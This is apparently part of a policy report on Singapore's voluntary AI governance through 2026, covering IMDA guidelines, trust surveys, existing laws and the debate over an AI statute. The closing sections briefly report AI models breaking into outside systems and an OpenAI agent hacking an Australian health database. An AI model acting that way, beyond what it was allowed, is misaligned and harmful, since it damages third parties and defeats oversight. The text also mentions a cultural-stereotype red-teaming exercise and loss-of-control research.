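IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*, launched on 20 July 2026, ask companies to publish an "info card" for any generative AI chatbot they offer to customers or the public. The card is organised around four questions that local users raised in interviews: what the chatbot can and cannot do, how safe and reliable it is, what happens to users' data, and how to report a problem. It should give at least one substantive answer to each. A warning that the chatbot makes factual errors and that users should check important answers would count as substantive, but "We take safety seriously" would not. The company should also show a short safety statement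 and a link to the card when someone first uses the chatbot.

The guidelines let companies describe in words how well their safeguards work instead of publishing test scores. A company that builds on someone else's model only has to disclose the information reasonably available to it. A card may therefore help a parent decide whether a chatbot suits a child, but it won't always let the parent compare the safety of two chatbots.

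Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026) reports that organisations including Google, Meta, DBS, OCBC, Singapore Airlines and the health technology agency Synapxe intend to use the guidelines as a reference over the following 12 months. Intending to use them as a reference is a weaker commitment than promising to publish a card. IMDA and PDPC issued several other documents on the same day, including new advisory guidelines on personal data in generative AI, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA and PDPC publish guides relating to generative AI, digital twin technology* (2026).

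Later that week, Singapore Business Review's *IMDA-IAPP pact expands AI governance training* (2026) reported a three-year partnership between IMDA and the IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals, to expand training in AI governance and data protection. The partnership adds a second way to provide the training that the 2019 strategy promised.

IMDA's latest guidance is for people who use personal AI agents, such as OpenClaw, which can manage a person's email or make bookings. IMDA issued it with the Cyber Security Agency and GovTech on 6 November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Thinking of using a personal AI agent?* (2026), the main advice is that users should start with read-only access and low-risk accounts, approve important actions one at a time, and never give an agent their passwords. They should also keep agents away from accounts for banking, government services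 and healthcare.

The advice on banking came in the same month as the plan to make agentic transactions a national mission for finance. The two are compatible if the mission produces agents that banks have tested and can supervise, because the advisory is about agents that people connect to their accounts themselves. But customers may find it hard to tell the two kinds of agent apart, and according to the advisory, users remain responsible for what their agents do.

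### Which commitments have an output?

The table matches IMDA's outputs with the main commitments of 2019 and 2023.

| Commitment | Main output | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2019: guides to self-assessment | ISAGO | January 2020 |
| 2019: technical solutions for explainable AI | Explainability test in AI Verify | May 2022 |
| 2019: training in AI ethics and governance | Partnership with the IAPP | July 2026 |
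| 2019: frameworks for particular sectors | Mostly the work of sector regulators | Various |
| 2023: regular updates to the frameworks | Generative AI framework; agentic AI framework | May 2024; January 2026 |
| 2023: clear responsibilities in the supply chain | Accountability dimension of the generative AI framework | May 2024 |
| 2023: tools and services | Project Moonshot; Assurance Pilot and Sandbox; Starter Kit | 2024; 2025; 2026 |
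| 2023: technical standards | ISO/IEC 42119-8 | In development |
| 2023: a domestic testing and certification sector | AI Tester Accreditation Programme | Announced May 2026 |
| 2023: trials of watermarks | None reported in the 2026 update | |
| 2023: trials of model cards | None reported; the chatbot info card is similar | July 2026 |

The clearest gap is watermarking. The generative AI framework recommends ways to mark AI output, but the government's 2026 account of its work on the trusted environment does not mention a trial. Agencies may have run one without publicising it, but companies have no published Singaporean results showing which watermarks survive editing or how often detectors make mistakes.

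The info card partly takes the place of the model card trials, although it describes the chatbot rather than the underlying model. IMDA chose to cover applications because they are what most consumers use. The card therefore leaves out information that only the model's developer has, such as its internal safety tests.

The promised research "around alignment and evaluations" has produced more visible results in evaluation. In late 2024 IMDA and Humane Intelligence, which specialises in testing AI, ran a red-teaming exercise with more than 350 participants from nine countries. The participants looked for cultural stereotypes in four language models, using both English and regional languages. Tests written only in English could miss such stereotypes.

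The main public output on alignment is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which came out of an April 2025 conference of more than 100 experts. It sorts research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after deployment. The last area is relevant to the fear of losing control of AI, which NAIS 2.0 mentions. But the consensus is an agenda for researchers, and none of IMDA's tools for companies tests for loss of control.

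## Have voluntary frameworks produced a trusted environment?

In its 2026 update, the Singapore government says it has "built up a trusted environment for AI", and lists the frameworks, guidelines and tools it has issued since 2023 as support. NAIS 2.0 defines a trusted environment as one where people are confident that their interests are protected. To prove its claim, the government would need evidence that people have this confidence and that it is justified. Most of the published figures instead measure how much testing takes place or how many firms use AI.

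### Activity and adoption

The AI Verify Foundation's 250 corporate members and the sandbox's 30 tested applications show that many companies find IMDA's programmes worth their time, but these figures don't measure whether customers are safer. Companies that volunteer for tests probably govern their AI better than those that don't, so even excellent sandbox results would reveal little about the rest of the market.

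By IMDA's count, the share of small and medium-sized firms using AI rose from 4.2% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024, and the share of larger firms rose from 44.0% to 62.5%. This is consistent with the frameworks having worked, since the strategies argue that trust leads to adoption. But AI also became much cheaper and more useful in the same period, so one would expect such a rise even if the frameworks had done nothing. The government writes in the update that the cost of deploying AI has "fallen dramatically".

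The timing also suggests that the frameworks were not the main cause of adoption. A shop that began using a chatbot in early 2024 did so before IMDA finished its framework for generative AI, and more than a year before the assurance sandbox opened. Comparing firms that used AI Verify with similar firms that did not would provide better evidence, but the adoption figures don't separate the two groups.

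Firms' use of AI is also weak evidence that the people affected by it trust it. If an employer starts screening applicants with AI, adoption rises whether or not the applicants trust the system.

Even people who choose to use AI may not trust it. The polling company Ipsos (2026) found that majorities in every Asia-Pacific market it surveyed, from 52% in Australia to 79% in China, did not always trust AI tools but used them anyway. The consultancy EY found a similar pattern with AI that acts on a person's behalf. In its *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows* (2026), 15% of respondents in Singapore had used such AI in the previous six months, although security remained the greatest concern.

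### Public trust

The survey result most favorable to the government comes from Ipsos, which polled 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. In Singapore, 81% of respondents trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI's yearly review of AI data. The average across countries was 54%, and the United States had the lowest share, at 31%.

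*Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025), from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, found in a national online survey of adult residents that people trusted the government, local universities and the Singapore military to oversee AI. This is strong evidence that Singaporeans trust their government on AI, but weaker evidence that IMDA's frameworks are the reason, since people also trusted the military, which did not write the Model Framework. People seem to extend a general trust in national institutions to AI, and they might have done so without any framework.

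They trust companies much less. In a consumer survey of 1,500 people in Singapore by Qualtrics, 68% believed AI would benefit society but only 40% trusted companies to use it responsibly, according to Campaign Asia's *Singapore's AI optimism highest globally but AI-powered customer service is failing*. The questions and samples differ from those of Ipsos, so the 81% and 40% figures are only roughly comparable. Still, the gap is awkward for a voluntary approach, which leaves companies to decide whether to test their systems and what to do about the results.

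The Institute of Singapore Chartered Accountants (ISCA) notes that 58% of Ipsos's respondents in Singapore felt anxious about AI in both 2025 and 2026. The frameworks may have kept anxiety from rising as AI grew more capable, or they may have had no effect. ISCA also cites reports that link the anxiety to jobs, privacy and the economy.

In Blackbox's *SensingSG Q2 2026 Special Report* (2026), however, 63% of Singaporeans said AI tools had improved their quality of life over the past year, and 10% said the tools had made it worse.

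All these surveys measure how people feel about AI, but the definition also requires that people be protected. People's confidence in a chatbot can differ from how safe it is; they can trust one that leaks personal data, for example. Showing that people are protected would require data on how often AI systems harm people in Singapore and whether tested systems do so less often.

### The case for voluntary frameworks

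The government argues that it should learn before it legislates. In the 2026 update, it writes that it has found it useful "to first test our assumptions" through voluntary frameworks, training and sector guidance, and that it "will not hesitate to regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". AI agents are a good example. In July 2026, Josephine Teo said their risks are "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). A law drafted in 2023 would have concentrated on chatbots, whereas IMDA could revise its framework for agents four months after publishing it.

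Singapore's size strengthens the argument. In *Assurance as Infrastructure*, Lim How Khang, who teaches law and computer science at Singapore Management University, argues that a small, open economy cannot use its own statutes to change how companies build the most advanced models. If a demanding rule applied only in Singapore, a developer might withhold its product there. Tests that other countries accept are more attractive to companies, which can use one set of results in several markets.

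This benefit depends on other governments. Lim writes that assurance "is worth little if no one else honours it", and that it becomes a compliance cost if countries in the region each demand their own audits and labels. The ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which Southeast Asian governments planned to sign in late 2026, will be an early indicator. Lim expects its AI provisions to be non-binding, but its arrangements for common standards could help countries recognise one another's tests.

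Voluntary guidance can also become compulsory in practice. Lim suggests this could happen through procurement, insurance and companies' checks on their suppliers. If a large bank refuses to buy software without a test report, its suppliers have to get one, even though no law requires it.

### The laws that already bind companies

Defenders of the voluntary approach also point out that the law provides protection alongside the frameworks. Lim describes existing law as an "enforced floor" beneath them, to which Parliament adds narrow laws when a particular harm becomes urgent. MDDI makes the same argument in its replies to Parliament. These laws apply to a harm whatever technology causes it, except for the election law, which specifically covers digitally generated or manipulated content.

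| Law | What it covers | Use or status |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Act | Organisations' handling of personal data, including in AI systems | Penalties totalling S$1 million in the SingHealth case |
| Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act | Deepfakes of candidates in online election advertising | Passed in about five weeks in late 2024 |
| Online Criminal Harms Act | Scams and other online crime, with or without AI | Directives to Meta, Apple and Google since September 2025 |
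| Protection from Scams Act | Transfers to suspected scammers | Since 2025, police can order banks to restrict a person's account |
| Workplace Fairness Act | Unfair employment decisions, including those made with AI tools | Not yet in force in July 2026 |

The Personal Data Protection Act has the widest reach of these, because so many AI systems handle information about people. *PDCP sets guardrails for personal data in GenAI development* (Singapore Business Review, 2026) covers PDPC's July 2026 guidelines on generative AI. The guidelines are only advisory, but a company that ignores them may break the Act.

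Parliament has also passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, which sets up a commission to help victims of online harms. MDDI (2026) still described the Act as upcoming in February. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, job applicants who suspect that an AI tool discriminated against them can already ask Singapore's fair employment watchdog for help.

Regulators do enforce these laws. Besides the SingHealth penalties, Lim cites S$27.45 million that MAS collected from nine financial institutions in July 2025. These cases are good evidence that Singapore punishes breaches of binding rules, but the first concerned a data breach and the second money-laundering controls, so neither shows what happens to a company that deploys a badly tested model.

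Parliament can act quickly, but Lim observes that the system moves fastest on the harms most visible to citizens, such as scams and election deepfakes. When a biased model turns someone down for a job, that person may never learn that a model was involved. Such harms produce fewer complaints, so Parliament has less reason to act on them quickly.

### The case against

Ruling party and opposition MPs have both raised the main weaknesses of the voluntary approach, usually in questions to MDDI.

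#### Companies can decline

In May 2026 Sylvia Lim, an opposition MP, asked what would turn the voluntary framework for agentic AI into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) did not specify what would trigger that change. It replied that uses of agents and the right safeguards were still evolving, and that it would watch how sectors applied the principles and adjust the framework as necessary.

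Companies with weak products have the most to lose from voluntary testing. Sector regulators can put pressure on banks and hospitals, but a companion chatbot company may have no regulator asking how it tested its product. According to Xinhua, IMDA chose chatbots for its July 2026 transparency guidelines partly because of concerns about the safety of minors and "risks to mentally vulnerable users". But the guidelines are voluntary, so even the providers of the chatbots that are riskiest for lonely teenagers can ignore them.

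#### Nobody checks the self-assessments

After Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, Cai Yinzhou, a member of the ruling party, asked how MDDI would audit AI models for compliance with the Model Framework and whether IMDA would make content filters and watermarks compulsory for high-risk tools. MDDI replied in February 2026 that testing standards and technical solutions were "still developing" and that it would update its policies as they matured, but it did not describe any audit.

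This answer is reasonable for test scores, since fining a company for failing an unreliable test would be arbitrary. It is less convincing for simpler duties. The agentic framework already advises companies to tell users upfront that they are dealing with an agent, and a regulator could check that without a new testing standard.

#### Victims gain no new remedy

In May 2026, Cai raised the problem that a language model's output varies, so it can cause serious harm even after a company has taken reasonable precautions. Cai asked whether the ministry was considering strict liability, under which a company pays for certain harms even if it was careful. MDDI (2026) replied that courts can apply existing principles of contract law and tort law (the law on civil wrongs). The ministry also said it shared Cai's concerns and would study whether there were gaps in accountability.

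Existing law may not help much in the case Cai described. Someone who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. If a company tested its medical chatbot properly and it still gave a patient a dangerous answer, that patient might lose. If the company had also followed IMDA's frameworks, the claim could be even harder to win. But strict liability might discourage companies from offering useful medical tools.

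#### IMDA promotes the industry it regulates

The objection to IMDA's double role rests mostly on inference. The members who questioned MDDI in these exchanges did not raise it, so the ministry has not had to answer it. There is no public evidence that IMDA has weakened a framework to please the industry, but its incentives to do so are clear. It wants AI companies to grow in Singapore, works with some of the largest through the AI Verify Foundation, writes the guidance they follow, and publishes the adoption figures by which people judge its success.

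The arrangement has advantages, since companies may be more willing to bring an unfinished product to an agency that wants them to succeed, and IMDA learns from the tests. PDPC, which is part of IMDA, also took enforcement action in the SingHealth case, which involved a public healthcare group. But PDPC was enforcing an Act of Parliament, whereas IMDA's AI frameworks have no penalties, so nobody has yet seen how IMDA would treat a valued company that broke them. The conflict would become more serious if the frameworks became compulsory and IMDA had to enforce them.

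### Is Singapore moving towards a horizontal AI law?

A horizontal law would apply to AI across all sectors, including those without an active regulator. In October 2025 Andre Low, an opposition member, asked whether the government planned new legislative powers over agentic AI. MDDI replied that existing guidelines and regulations applied to agents and that the government was "reviewing how to adapt and strengthen" them. Lawyers writing for Legal 500, a guide to the legal profession, concluded that the government was not then seeking to enact AI regulation.

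In the May 2026 update, the government went a little further and undertook to assess "the need for horizontal AI legislation", while keeping its approach "practical and calibrated". It set no deadline and did not promise to publish the result. In August, Lim still saw "no immediate plans" for such a law.

Ministers changed their tone in September, after several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. Teo wrote that AI would in time need arrangements like those in civil aviation, where passengers board planes because thousands of standards and regulations keep them safe (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). The comparison is significant for a government that relies on voluntary frameworks, because airlines cannot opt out of safety rules. For now, though, Teo described more testing, research and practical guidance.

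Later that month, Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, took the subject to the United Nations. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) reports that he called for common rules, testing standards and potentially a new international institution to manage AI risks. His proposal fits the argument that Singapore is too small to change advanced models by itself. It may do less to build trust at home, because people in Singapore had little confidence in international organisations, according to the RSIS survey.

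The need for help from abroad became clearer when an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian health database. Lim had warned in August that Singapore's approach works least well in such cases, because an attack from overseas may involve no company in Singapore that a regulator can hold responsible. On 13 October K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, said the government had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others for transparency and early warning of incidents. "Countries have to work with them," he said, as quoted in *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (Khoo, 2026). The companies could refuse this request.

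At home, the government's tone has changed more than its position. On 6 October Teo said Singapore was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*. The next day Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told Parliament that existing rules applied to agents and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them. His words, quoted in Elysia Tan's *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026), are almost identical to MDDI's reply to Low a year earlier. In the meantime, the review had produced IMDA's agentic framework but no binding rules.

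Finance has moved faster. The same newspaper reported that MAS had rolled out its AI risk management guidelines and would consult the sector in 2027 on further guidance for agents. *Singapore moves to strengthen IP framework amid rise of AI* (Zaidi, 2026) reported in August that the government had also sought public views on AI and intellectual property, including whether developers may train AI on copyrighted works. Neither step is a law governing AI across sectors, and there is no public sign of a bill or consultation on one.

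The latest ministerial statement came on 4 November, when Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, responded to a proposal by Tin Pei Ling, a Member of Parliament, for a national registry where people could verify an AI agent's identity and what it may do. Lau supported the aim but preferred to build on emerging industry standards first, according to Abdeen (2026) in *Who answers for AI agents?*. IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and two other companies whether the internet's domain name system, which matches web addresses to computers, could identify agents across platforms. The government will then assess whether Singapore also needs a registry.
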